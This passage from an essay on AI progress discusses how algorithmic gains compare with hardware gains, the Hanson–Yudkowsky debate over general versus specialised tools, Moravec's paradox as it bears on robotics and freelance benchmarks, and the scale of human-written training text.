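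If the trend is real, the most valuable change in the period was the transformer, and its value was hard to recognise even though it takes only about 40 lines in Karpathy's program. Someone who tested it against an LSTM with very little compute would have seen a useful improvement, but not a gain of a factor of hundreds. Other short ideas may look useless at every scale their inventors can test. If so, finding a learning method takes large computers as well as clever people, even if the method is short.

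Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they credit to better hardware over ten years. This counts somewhat against forecasts that one graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system, although those forecasts assume a new method that wouldn't depend on scale in the same way. It also means algorithms may improve more slowly if growth in computing power slows. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the rate at which the largest training runs have grown.

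A yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the method used for comparison. If developers kept building larger transformers with one fixed improvement that halved the computation, their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with model size. The improvement over ordinary transformers would stay at a factor of two, so yearly progress by that comparison would be zero. Forecasters who use such a rate, as Cotra did, need to specify the baseline.

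### One general tool or many?

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero revived an old argument over whether a simple design could be enough. Its predecessor had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had first been trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games, yet it played better. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson, who had long argued with him about whether a better architecture could make one AI system far more capable than the rest.

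According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the specific ones. He argued that computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities before AlphaGo Zero, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, but that none had brought machines close to human breadth. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the combinations is the hard part. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool and gave little evidence about whether a few tools could ever do most of the work in an economy.

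He also said that the complexity of the strongest and broadest systems would be better evidence. One reader who leaned towards his side said he would change his mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex.

Language models have since provided that evidence, and by this test the hand-written part of the design has stayed simple. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that an off-the-shelf transformer with a great deal of computation had beaten all sorts of specialised programs, often after seeing just a few examples of the task. Programming contests later gave a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, which the company had tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics and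 given hand-designed strategies for choosing among its answers, with the later general model o3. o3 did better without such strategies, and it had developed its own ways of checking its work during reinforcement learning.

Specialisation still helps, though. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that beat the highest human score at the 2026 olympiad. Its developers started from a general model, collected contest problems, generated worked solutions, trained it on both, and had it revise its programs repeatedly. They specialised the training data and the answering procedure, but didn't have to write the contest algorithms themselves.

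Hanson could fairly reply that a trained model is complex. Its billions of parameters may well hold the many specific tools he expected. He makes two claims, that a broadly capable system contains a great deal of detail and that people have to build most of that detail by hand. The first claim still looks right, but the second has held up poorly, because one learning method has filled in most of the detail from data.

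### Moravec's prediction

Some abilities have been much easier to build than others. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play draughts or do intelligence tests like an adult, yet could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has spent hundreds of millions of years improving sight and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning is not especially difficult and only seems so because we are bad at it. He therefore expected recently evolved skills to be easier to build into machines than old ones. Worden's speed limit on evolution also supports this expectation, since it leaves little room for new design in a recent skill.

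AI's progress in mathematics supports Moravec, but robots have lagged behind. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person had to place its stones on the board. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. This was an advance, but the robot sometimes failed at jobs that most people find easy.

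Other abilities did not follow the pattern that those older in evolution are harder to build. Sight is extremely old, yet neural networks were classifying photographs well by 2012, long before any could do research mathematics. Language is recent, but computers could play chess well decades before they could use language well. Robots can even learn some kinds of movement quickly. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and the real robot could then walk too.

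The supply of examples and easily obtained feedback explains this order better than the age of the skill does. The internet had millions of labelled photographs and trillions of words. A simulator can provide years of walking practice in minutes, and Lean can check every step of a proof. Housework has far less of both. A written recipe may include folding in the egg whites, but not how hard to press on the spoon, and a robot in a real kitchen can practise only in real time and breaks things.

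Ordinary paid work lies between these extremes. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for each of two other leading models. All the projects are done on a computer, so the index can't test Moravec's claim about movement. It does show that a developer can have a model capable of extraordinary mathematics while its best agent still fails at most commissions a competent freelancer could complete. Many of these commissions depend on how something looks or on keeping a large set of files consistent, and no program can check these qualities the way Lean checks a proof.

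After a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, it is also risky to assume that the skills that are hardest for AI today will remain the hardest. Moravec's argument is about how much design a skill needs, but AI may acquire a skill late simply because nobody has yet collected the right data.

### The text that other people wrote

The largest source of examples is human writing, which the arguments from the genome leave out. A language model learns from the writing of a large part of literate humanity. At 3 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens hold 4.5 × 10^13 bits, which is 70,000 times the capacity of our functional DNA and 1,500 times the most that Zheng and Meister think one person could take in over a century.

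People also learn from writing, but a person can read only a tiny part of what exists. Most of what separates a mathematician from an illiterate farmer of 10,000 years ago therefore has to come from the little that one person can take in. Language models learn from far more of the same writing, which helps explain how they can be so capable while learning so much less efficiently than children.

The training text also contains results that other people had to search for. A model trained on a proof doesn't have to try the thousands of approaches that failed before someone found it. The developers' accounts leave out nearly all of this work. Typing 11 trillion words at 120 words a minute, the speed of Zheng and Meister's advanced typist, would take about 760,000 working years, even if every writer already knew what to say.

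AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, but it could play millions of games against itself under exact rules that settled who won. Science and everyday life have no such simulator. Nobody yet knows what it would cost to train a system that had to work out mathematics, medicine and law without reading what people have written about them.
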